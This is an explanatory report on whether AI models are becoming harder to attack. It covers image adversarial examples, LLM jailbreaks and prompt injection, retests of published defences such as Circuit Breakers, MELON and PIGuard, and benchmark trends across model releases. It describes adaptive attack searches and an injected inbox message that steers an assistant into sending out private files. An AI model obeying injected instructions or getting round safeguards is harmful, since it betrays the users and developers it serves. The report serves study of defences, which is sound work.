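# Trends in adversarial robustness: are attacks on AI models harder to find, and are the models more robust?

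## What it means for attacks to be harder to find and for a model to be robust

An adversarial attack on an AI model is an input chosen to make the model do something its developer or user does not want. A model is robust to the extent that it withstands such attacks. Researchers in adversarial machine learning studied them well before chatbots, first on spam filters and image classifiers.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, reported that the protections of some AI systems had improved greatly, although testers had still found a way past the protections of every system they tried. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argued that attacks on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) are so hard to define and evaluate that another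 decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. That paper, written for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), was first posted ten months before the Institute's report.

### A photograph and a question

The standard example comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the colour values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the classifier labelled the altered copy "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), which reprints the picture.

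Random noise of the same size would rarely do this. A simple classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Random changes push the total up about as often as down, so they mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the direction of each change so that they all pushed the total the same way. If the input has *n* values, the average weight has size *m* and each value moves by ε, the total shifts by ε × *m* × *n*. With 150,000 colour values, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.007, the total moves by 10.5, though each value contributes only 0.00007 on average. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. The weakness has practical consequences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US standards agency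 NIST, mentions altered images that led classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

With a chatbot, the input is text and the unwanted result is usually an answer. Suppose a user asks for help making a weapon, and the model refuses, as its developer trained it to. The user then keeps changing the form of the request, but not its meaning, until the model answers. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues give is that the altered request falls outside the examples the developer used to teach the model to refuse, but the model can still readily interpret it.

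The photograph case is much easier to measure, because "gibbon" is plainly the wrong answer and the attacker has to keep the change too small to notice. A chatbot user can type anything, and somebody has to decide whether the reply was harmful.

### Kinds of attack and ways of counting them

A jailbreak is an attack by the user that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. Some jailbreaks work for a single request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new one for each question. Researchers decide how many requests it must cover and how good the answers must be. In Anthropic's tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that guard the company's models, participants had to find one strategy for eight harmful queries, and a reply counted as a success if it scored at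 least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute looks for jailbreaks whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable unguarded model. An attack could therefore count as universal by Anthropic's standard but not by the Institute's.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party. For example, a person asks an AI assistant to sort an inbox, and one message contains a stranger's instructions to send private files elsewhere. According to Vassilev and colleagues, language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and outside material through the same channel. They call this attack indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from a user's own attempts to override the developer's instructions.

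Safeguards are all the measures against misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, screen inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, ban abusive accounts, and fix weaknesses that testers report.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule (such as a search for certain words) or another language model. The ASR also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per request. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests ten times, and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them and never on the rest, the ASR is 5% per attempt and 50% per request.

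Testers also set an attack budget, which is the number of attempts or the amount of computation they allow the attacker. Search cost is the expert time, queries, computation or money the attacker uses before finding a working attack. Some testers run a static attack set, which is the same collection of attack prompts for every model. Others use adaptive attacks, which they design or tune against the defence they are testing.

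### Three claims about difficulty

People who say that AI models are getting harder to attack may mean that a given attack succeeds less often, that a working attack takes more effort to find, or that no working attack exists within stated limits on the attacker. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

Lower success rates are the easiest to show. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network that read handwritten digits got 89.4% of their altered images wrong, while a network of the same kind trained on such images got 17.9% wrong. That is a large improvement against one quick method of altering images, but the figures don't show how the second network would have done against a different method. For language models, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) charts developers' own figures on prompt injection for major models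 released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over that period but stayed relatively high.

Old attacks can stop working while new ones remain easy to find. Many leading models now resist most of the well-known jailbreak methods, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and people continue to find new methods. If a new one takes an afternoon to find, as the old one did, then attacks are no harder to find, even though the old attack's success rate has collapsed. Attacks can also become harder to find but work just as well once found. The UK AI Security Institute compared two systems that differed about fortyfold in the expert effort needed to break them, yet the attacks worked about equally well once the experts had them.

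The claim that no working attack exists within a budget is much stronger, and testing can refute it but never fully establish it. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI announced a ranking of models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while under identical conditions the testers found no attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that met their standard. This is good evidence that the second pair costs more to break than the first, but the testers may have missed a cheap attack that their methods didn't cover. Rando and colleagues' doubts concern such missed attacks. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but see hardly any improvement against the worst case.

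### Many attempts at a small chance

Attacks can become much harder to find without the model becoming robust. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first success is then 1/*p*. If safeguards cut *p* from 10% to 0.25%, expected attempts rise from 10 to 400.

The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which makes the chance of at least one success

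1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For an attacker with 1,000 attempts at 0.25% each, this is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^1000, or about 92%.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of a success if *p* = 10% | Chance of a success if *p* = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 65% | 2.5% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 22% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 92% |

The defender here has made a fortyfold improvement, and a tester who stops after ten attempts will nearly always report that the system withstood them. But a patient attacker still gets through about eleven times in twelve. Whether 400 attempts is a lot depends on how much money or time each one takes. Automated queries at one cent each would cost four dollars in total, while a person spending ten minutes on each attempt would need almost 67 hours.

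The formula also converts a success rate over several attempts into a rate per attempt. A 50% success rate within ten attempts corresponds to about 6.7% per attempt, so comparing one model's ten-attempt figure with another's single-attempt figure will show a gap even if the models are equally easy to attack.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose the 0.25% is an average over many requests, of which one in 400 always gets an answer and the rest never do. Repeating any one request a thousand times then gains the attacker nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* rises during the search. The provider can also limit the number of attempts without changing *p*. If it bans an account after 20 suspicious queries, an attacker with a 0.25% chance per query has about a 5% chance of success before the ban, though he may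 be able to continue from another account.

### The model and the system around it

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface and content filters. Model robustness is the trained model's own resistance to attacks, without outer filters, while system robustness is the resistance of the whole deployed product, including its filters, monitors and account controls.

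It is easy to mistake attacks being harder to find for the model being more robust. Suppose again that a model gives a harmful answer on 10% of attempts, and that the developer adds a filter that catches 39 of every 40 such answers. The attacker's chance of success per attempt drops to 0.25%. The expected number of attempts needed for one success rises from 10 to 400, as before, even though the model has not changed.

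Someone who can only type into the product faces the whole system and may not care whether the model or a separate safeguard stopped him. The difference matters when an attacker can get the model without the safeguards around it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute points out that whoever runs such a model can disable the monitors and easily remove the trained refusals, and that the developer cannot patch the downloaded copy. The Institute also notes that some monitoring models cover only one category of request, and it often found jailbreaks much more easily for requests outside biological misuse. Difficulty finding jailbreaks for biological misuse may therefore reveal little about how the same model responds to a request about, for example, fraud.

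### What the attacker contributes to the measurement

Testers measure a model's robustness indirectly, by attacking it, so the result depends on their skill, patience and tools as well as on the defence. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts to develop a comparable attack, so the same system would look much more secure if novices tested it. This was less of a problem with image classifiers, because automated methods could search for damaging changes better than people could. For language models, however, Rando and colleagues report that the best attacks often come from human experts.

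How hard an attack is to find also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues separate white-box attackers, who know everything about a model, including its parameters, from black-box attackers, who know very little about it and may only be able to send queries. A developer who reveals less about a system can therefore make attacks harder for outsiders to find without making the model more robust.

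Chouldechova and colleagues formally treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has a definite value only once the researcher has specified what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and what constraints, resources and information the attacker has. Two rates are comparable only if their underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

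A rise between two tests in the effort needed to find an attack can thus have several causes. The developer may have trained a more resistant model, put a filter around the old one, or patched the attacks that testers found last time. The testers may have had less skill, time or access. The judge may have applied a stricter standard for what counts as a harmful answer. Changes in the testers or the judge can also hide an improvement. For example, if attackers get better every year and the effort they need stays flat, the defence has probably been getting stronger.

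Researchers can tell many of these causes apart if they have enough access. If the developer has only patched known attacks, the old attacks will fail, but new ones will take as much effort to find as before. Testing the model with the filter switched off shows how much of the resistance came from the model itself. Having the new testers also attack the older system shows whether a change in testers affected the results. Scoring the old answers with the new judge shows whether a change in scoring did.

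## Published defences retested by stronger attackers

Researchers who publish a defence usually attack it themselves and report that few attacks succeed. Other researchers can then retest it by studying how it works, building an adaptive attack and comparing their success rate on the same kind of task with the published one. Suppose the inventors report 2% and the second team reaches 96%. The defence is the same in both tests, so the inventors' figure was low because they had not searched hard enough for successful attacks.

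A retest can refute a published claim, but it is a poor way to follow a trend, because it gives two figures for one defence at about the same time. To know whether defences are improving, researchers need to test defences from different years against attacks of roughly equal strength. They eventually became able to do this for image classifiers, after years of broken defences.

### Image defences that only obstructed the search

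To make a classifier mislabel a photograph, an attacker must work out which way to shift each colour value. If he has the model's parameters, he can calculate the gradient, which shows how a tiny increase in each value would change the model's error. He shifts every value slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this a few dozen times without exceeding the permitted change.

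Some defences block this calculation but leave the model as vulnerable as before. For example, a defence might round every colour value before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change then usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. But images that fool the classifier still exist, and the attacker can often find them by calculating the gradient as though there were no rounding.

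Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, recounts two rounds of retests in which he took part. In the first, he, Anish Athalye and David Wagner examined the defences that appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The vast majority had not improved robustness, but had made the model so hard to optimise over that standard attacks usually failed, while slightly modified ones succeeded. In the second, Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry picked thirteen newer defences. Carlini expected to find that the field had "undeniably" improved, but the four broke all thirteen defences in two months.

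Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, so the inventors had become more careful in one way. But those attacks were too weak, and the defences failed for essentially the same reason as in 2018. Carlini was most worried that the inventors knew about this flaw and argued at length that their own defences didn't have it.

Carlini gives some reasons why published figures come out too low. Researchers who have spent six months on a defence have little incentive to break it, because they would then have nothing to publish. Good attacks also take time and a way of thinking that most machine learning researchers haven't practised. And each big conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, so some inevitably went to reviewers who couldn't tell a strong evaluation from a weak one. None of these reasons implies bad faith. Carlini didn't answer the question in his title. He thought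 evaluations were arguably getting better, but he couldn't say the same of the defences.

### Measurable progress on CIFAR-10

Francesco Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in 2020 to try to settle such questions with one standard test. More than 3,000 papers had appeared on the subject, and it was unclear which methods worked. The longest of its lists uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (hence "8/255"), and any wrong label counts as a success. Every model faces AutoAttack, a set of four automated attacks that need no tuning for the individual defence. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. If somebody lowers a model's accuracy further with an adaptive attack,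 RobustBench records the lower figure as well.

An ordinary classifier on RobustBench's list labels 94.78% of the images correctly without an attack and 0% under attack. The best entries from each year are below, except for 2022, when no entry beat the 2021 figure.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Training images added to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | none |
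| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | from outside sources |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | from outside sources |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | from outside sources |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

The 2018 entry comes from Madry and colleagues, whose method of adversarial training underlies most of the later ones. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the model's average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average error on the worst permitted version of each image:

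minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no value in δ larger than 8/255.

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, δ the attacker's change to the image, f_θ the model and *L* the error. Finding the inner maximum is an attack, so the training program has to attack every image before learning from it.

In six years the share of images that the model gets wrong under attack fell from 56% to 26%. This is real progress on the stated problem, because the search for attacks takes little compute and is strong enough that a low success rate is evidence of robustness. Years of further attempts have only slightly lowered the robust accuracy of the leading adversarially trained models, but some other defences have lost their reported gains. The 2024 record holder with MeanSparse, an extra processing step, originally scored 75.28% on AutoAttack. An adaptive attack then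 lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the same network without MeanSparse, so the whole apparent gain had come from obstructing the search. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes this model as the most robust on the list and gives the 75.28% figure. Another defence on the list dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% after a tailored attack, and four others have robust accuracies under 2%.

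Progress has also slowed. Robust accuracy rose by nearly 22 points from the 2018 entry to the 2020 one, and by about 8 over the following four years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), which uses RobustBench's own ranking, still ranks the 2024 model first. Outside that ranking, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% on AutoAttack in 2025, about one point above the 2024 record, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a different type of network and trained it for much longer than usual.

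It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better methods, because the entries differ in network design, training budget and use of synthetic images (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026). Madry and colleagues' entry uses a network called WideResNet-34-10 and only the original training images. The best later entry with the same network and no added images, from 2022, scores 58.04%. As a rough estimate, then, a little under half of the 30-point gain came without a bigger network or more images, although the later models may have trained for longer.

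Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the 2024 record holder, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, a huge amount for a classifier of thumbnail-sized photographs. A common ten-step attack during training makes each training step take nine times as much computation as usual. They also fitted equations to many smaller training runs to predict how robustness grows with network size, number of images and image quality. From these equations, they predict that robustness will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 of the best chips of the time busy for roughly 3,000 years.

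In a small experiment, people also scored about 90% on the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues say this is because about a tenth of the images no longer look like what their labels say, so a perfect score would be meaningless. The model is about 16 points below the human score, compared with 26 points below a perfect score.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images than classifiers that had no adversarial training. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 5.85 percentage points below the best such classifier. Nearly all the models on the list were also compared with networks of the same or a similar design without adversarial training, and the robust models averaged 7.59 points lower.

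All of these results are for pixel changes of at most 8/255. The leaderboard gives no figures for attacks that rotate the picture or paint over a corner of it.

### Twelve language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues similarly retested twelve published defences of language models against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The fourteen researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues reported rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

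The defences work in four ways. Three add protective text to the prompt. One, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside material to keep the model focused on it. Three others train the model on examples of attacks. Four are separate filters that screen text for signs of an attack, including Google's commercial product Model Armor. The last two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the word. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still tries to take the same actions, the instructions for them must have come from the outside material.

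Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the promising ones and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to estimate which pieces of text to replace.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model to get higher scores. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per target.
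- Evolutionary search has one language model rewrite the best earlier attempts while another grades the results, with a limit of 800 queries per target.
- In the human attack, more than 500 people took part in an online competition for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers used whichever of the four attacks seemed most likely to work, rather than running them all. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated judges are unreliable.

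Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, a defence that optimises its protective text on known attacks, and the gradient method succeeded on 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded on 100% against Circuit Breakers, a form of training meant to interrupt harmful answers, and in every case tested against StruQ, which trains models to ignore injected instructions. The attacker could still replace the model's assigned task when Data Sentinel was in use, and the model performed the new task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

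The remaining defences protect AI agents against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as messages, calendars and travel bookings. Each scenario pairs a user's request with an action the attacker wants, and software checks whether the agent carried it out. The rates in the table are shares of scenarios. "Fixed attack" means the same standard injected text every time. The query figures are medians over the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

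| Outer defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Queries to first success | GPT-5 Mini: search | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
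| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search broke the undefended version in three-quarters of the scenarios. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time.

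With Gemini, most of the defences made little difference to the search. PIGuard had the largest effect, cutting the search's success rate from 100% to 71% and raising the median number of queries from 13 to 46. But it also blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini completed 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its resistance if it were tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

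Switching from undefended Gemini to undefended GPT-5 Mini raised the median number of queries more than adding any of the seven defences to Gemini did. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks, which might have given it an edge against itself, but it broke the ordinary Llama 3.3 just as quickly. So attacks do seem harder to find on some models than on others under the same search, though 58 automated queries is still a small obstacle. The trained model may not account for all of the difference, because a company can run safeguards behind its interface that outsiders don't know about.

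### The competition and the limits of the retest

The human attackers did better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both had tried, at least one participant succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. So in about nine scenarios, a working attack existed that the search had not found in 800 queries.

The comparison favoured the human attackers, because up to 500 people worked on a scenario independently, while the search ran only once per scenario. Restarting the search several times would probably have improved its results. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

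The 100% is also a share of scenarios, not submissions, and most submissions failed. With GPT-5 Mini behind Prompt Sandwiching, for example, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. The same competition could accurately be described as a total defeat for the defences or as evidence that each success takes hundreds of attempts. The low rates are also hard to interpret, because the participants ranged from experts to people who repeatedly submitted much the same text. In several cases attacks succeeded more often with a defence than without. For example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the PromptGuard filter, compared with 9.3% against the same model undefended. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More probably, different people, or people with more practice, tried the defended version.

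Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence holds, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of chips can overcome in a day isn't secure. This is a sensible standard for defences that claim to stop attacks altogether, but it doesn't distinguish a defence that makes attacks ten times harder from one that does nothing. The query counts in the table give only a partial measure of that difficulty, because they leave out the scenarios in which the search failed and the work of designing the search.

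The attackers also had a lot of information about the defences. The search received the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker would seldom see, and the reinforcement-learning attacker was given the method section of each defence's paper. The effect of this information varies. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defence and 95% with full information. Security researchers generally assume attackers know how a system works, because such details tend to leak.

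The twelve defences were tested differently, so attack success rates of 96% against one and 71% against another don't show which is stronger unless both come from AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues mostly evaluated each defence separately, whereas companies often use several together. They state that stacking filters doesn't solve the problem. Their search succeeded against MetaSecAlign alone in 96% of scenarios, after a median of 37 queries, and against MetaSecAlign with PIGuard in 64%, after a median of 93. The combination was clearly harder to break than MetaSecAlign alone, but it was still easy to break.

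They also left out defences in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any outside material. Injected text then cannot change the plan, so the attack would have failed automatically in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read a message before it can know what to do next. Without these defences, the study covers only those that try to make a model resist or recognise malicious text.

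### Why a failed search over text means little

An attacker can change each of the roughly 3,000 colour values in a small photograph by any small amount, and a single gradient calculation gives a useful direction for changing all of them at once. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the attacker can only replace one token with another, which may change the meaning completely. The gradient estimates the effect of an infinitesimal change, so it is a poor guide to the effect of replacing a token.

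The number of possible texts is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, texts of just 20 tokens. The best-known gradient attack on language models searches among texts of about this length. Nasr and colleagues note that its standard form makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. They still consider such methods unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that work directly with whole texts.

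It is also hard to define what an automated attack on a language model should search for. With images, the program maximises the model's error on the correct label. There is no formula for the harmfulness of an answer, so attackers have used substitutes, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. A reply can begin that way and contain nothing harmful, and a prompt that fails by this measure may be close to one that works. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this kind of optimisation is extremely inefficient and close to random search. Many of the best attacks use conversation over several turns or ordinary persuasion, which people can think of but a program that swaps tokens is unlikely to find.

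A failed search is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Suppose a tester initially thinks a defence has a 90% chance of being breakable. If the search finds a working attack 95% of the time when one exists, a failed search should lower that estimate to about 31%. If it finds one only 69% of the time, as in the comparison with human attackers, a failed search should lower the estimate only to about 74%. The CIFAR-10 searches are plausibly like the first case and searches over text like the second. The text searches may even find less than 69% of existing attacks, because the human participants may have missed some too.

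Weak search cannot explain every apparent gain in robustness, though. If the same search with the same budget breaks an older model quickly and a newer one slowly, the newer model is harder for that search to break, even if the search is weak. It is uncertain how far this result carries over to other attackers, because developers may have trained the newer model on exactly the kind of text that the search produces.

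### The argument that nobody can show progress

Rando and colleagues see these difficulties as part of a wider problem. An earlier version of their paper warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce" meaningful progress. The 2026 ICML version, which also has a blunter title, strengthened this slightly to "may be failing to produce". Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, also took part in the 2020 retests and *The Attacker Moves Second*. Few people know the subject better, but the overlap means that the three sets of conclusions are not independent.

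They first argue that jailbreaks are harder to define than image attacks. Image attacks need a limit on the size of the change, since turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because instructions for a weapon are harmful however the user asks for them. Some apparent successes are also trivial, since a user who gets the model to repeat a dangerous text he typed in has learned nothing. Prompt injection is somewhat better defined, because a tester can check whether the agent sent the forbidden email, but the attacker can still write whatever he likes.

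When attacks on images are limited to small changes, researchers can sometimes prove that no permitted change will alter the model's label. One model on RobustBench's list has such a proof for 32.24% of the test images, although it labels only 44.73% correctly before any changes are made. Nobody can give an equivalent proof when a jailbreak can have any length and form. Developers instead train models against known attacks or add filters, and cannot say in advance which new attacks these measures will stop.

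To evaluate a defence, testers have to measure how helpful the model remains over an unlimited range of tasks, because a defence that refuses every request is safe but useless. Companies also change their models without announcing it, and often patch an attack soon after somebody reports it. This protects users, but outsiders then can't tell whether a model has become more robust in general or only against the reported attack.

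One of the opposing views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. On this view, researchers chose small pixel changes because they were convenient, not because attackers restrict themselves to them, and real security is unsurprisingly harder to measure. This seems right, but it doesn't conflict with Rando and colleagues' main point, because a problem can be both more worth solving and harder to make visible progress on.

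Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot can simply never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must still recognise guacamole while never mistaking a cat for it. Some researchers have tried to prevent jailbreaks by finding and suppressing internal signals that precede harmful answers. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions, so there may be no single behaviour to rule out. They add that similar detectors for altered images looked promising until new attacks defeated them. Circuit Breakers, a defence of this kind, also failed when retested, which supports their argument.

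A more practical objection is that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough, even if no single layer is secure. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated systems whose details are kept secret. They point to other areas of security where this led to serious breaches. That is a reason to give testers better access, but it isn't evidence that the layers don't work. A company that aims to make attacks require a lot of effort can succeed without meeting the standard that Nasr and colleagues applied.

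The last view is that newer models are already harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. A lower average success rate prevents a lot of harm when thousands of casual users try attacks they read about online. But a determined group needs only one working attack to get help with a biological weapon, so a lower average helps against them only if it makes that attack too expensive or slow to find.

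The retitled paper's claim that the field "is not making any progress" is stronger than most of this argument supports. Difficulties with definitions, judges and silent updates prevent researchers from demonstrating progress, but progress could still be happening. The most direct evidence, the success of strong attackers against published defences, favours Rando and colleagues, at least for the defences that academics have been able to test.

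They recommend that researchers say whether a paper aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding, and that they choose narrower, exactly defined problems when the aim is understanding. For language models, they mention the possibility of letting the jailbreaker add only a prefix of fixed length, a restriction somewhat like the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Real attackers would ignore both limits, but a model that could not withstand the restricted attack would be very unlikely to withstand an unrestricted one.

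## The same attacks run on successive models

Researchers can test whether a new model is more robust than the one it replaces by running the same attacks on both and comparing the success rates. If the attacks are the same, a lower rate on the new model can't be due to a weaker attacker, though it could still be due to the developer having seen the attacks beforehand.

### Fixed prompts and fixed programs

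Some researchers run a fixed set of attacks on every model. Others use the same attack program on every model, in which a separate language model writes the prompts and usually revises them based on the target's replies. Each target then receives different prompts, although the method is the same.

Fixed prompts are easy to run again years later, but they only measure resistance to those prompts. A program that uses a language model to generate attacks can get around blocks on particular wordings. But the program stays the same only if researchers keep using the same language model, and they are often tempted to switch to a better one.

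A fixed set of prompts favors the newer model if researchers chose them because they worked on the older one. Suppose two equally robust models are each vulnerable to 10% of all plausible attacks, and that whether an attack works on one is independent of whether it works on the other. Of 100 attacks that worked on the older model, only about ten will work on the newer one, so the success rate falls from 100% to 10% even though the newer model is no more robust. Real attacks often work on more than one model, which makes the effect smaller. Researchers can check for it by also collecting attacks that work on the newer model and running them on the older one.

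### 726 prompts and eight releases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) sent the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) wrote the prompts, half of them text only and half with an image. The prompts concerned illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, and each model had to answer in a single turn. Raters who didn't know which model they were reading gave the replies 82,256 ratings, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The attack success rates below are the shares of prompts on which the model produced any harmful content.

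| Older and newer release | Prompts with an image | Text-only prompts | Overall change as stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 6.7% → 27.4% | 4.3% → 26.2% | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 3% → about 19% | under 3% → about 20% | +10% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 72% → 50% | 63% → 60% | −7% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 36% → 35.4% | 32% → 33.5% | −5% |

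The changes that Ford and colleagues state don't match the attack success rates they report. Going by the rates, success rose by about 21 percentage points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude, and hardly changed for Qwen. They also state that GPT's text-only rate fell by 4%, although it rose from 4.3% to 26.2% in their own figures. Both the stated changes and the rates have success rising for GPT and Claude and falling for Pixtral, but the size of these changes is uncertain, and so is the direction for Qwen. A separate statistical analysis of the harm ratings, which allowed for some raters being stricter than others, found only modest shifts for GPT and Qwen.

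The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often than their predecessors. An outright refusal gets the lowest harm score, so the attack success rate will probably rise if a model starts giving cautious, partial answers instead, even if those answers are of little use to an attacker. Claude had the highest refusal rates in both generations, and the lowest harm scores.

All 726 prompts were adversarial, so the results can't show whether Claude Sonnet 3.5 recognised attacks well or refused anything suspicious. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index of 56 models, addresses this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. A model loses points for refusing the harmless ones, so it can't get the top score by refusing everything.

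### Older GPT, Llama and Qwen models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, found the opposite trend, with attacks succeeding less often on newer models overall. The decline was clearest within a single model family. They wrote 60 malicious questions and applied 11 published jailbreak methods to each, which gave 660 attacks. They tested these on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from the GPT series. Their automated judge first removes irrelevant material from the response, then counts a success only if what remains completely answers the original question.

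Huang and colleagues noticed that small models sometimes resisted attacks because they couldn't follow the instructions in them. A complicated jailbreak may ask the model to carry out several steps, and a weak model loses track and produces nonsense. A low success rate on a small model is therefore poor evidence of robustness. If the newer models were also more capable, the decline is more impressive, because they should have been better at following the attacks.

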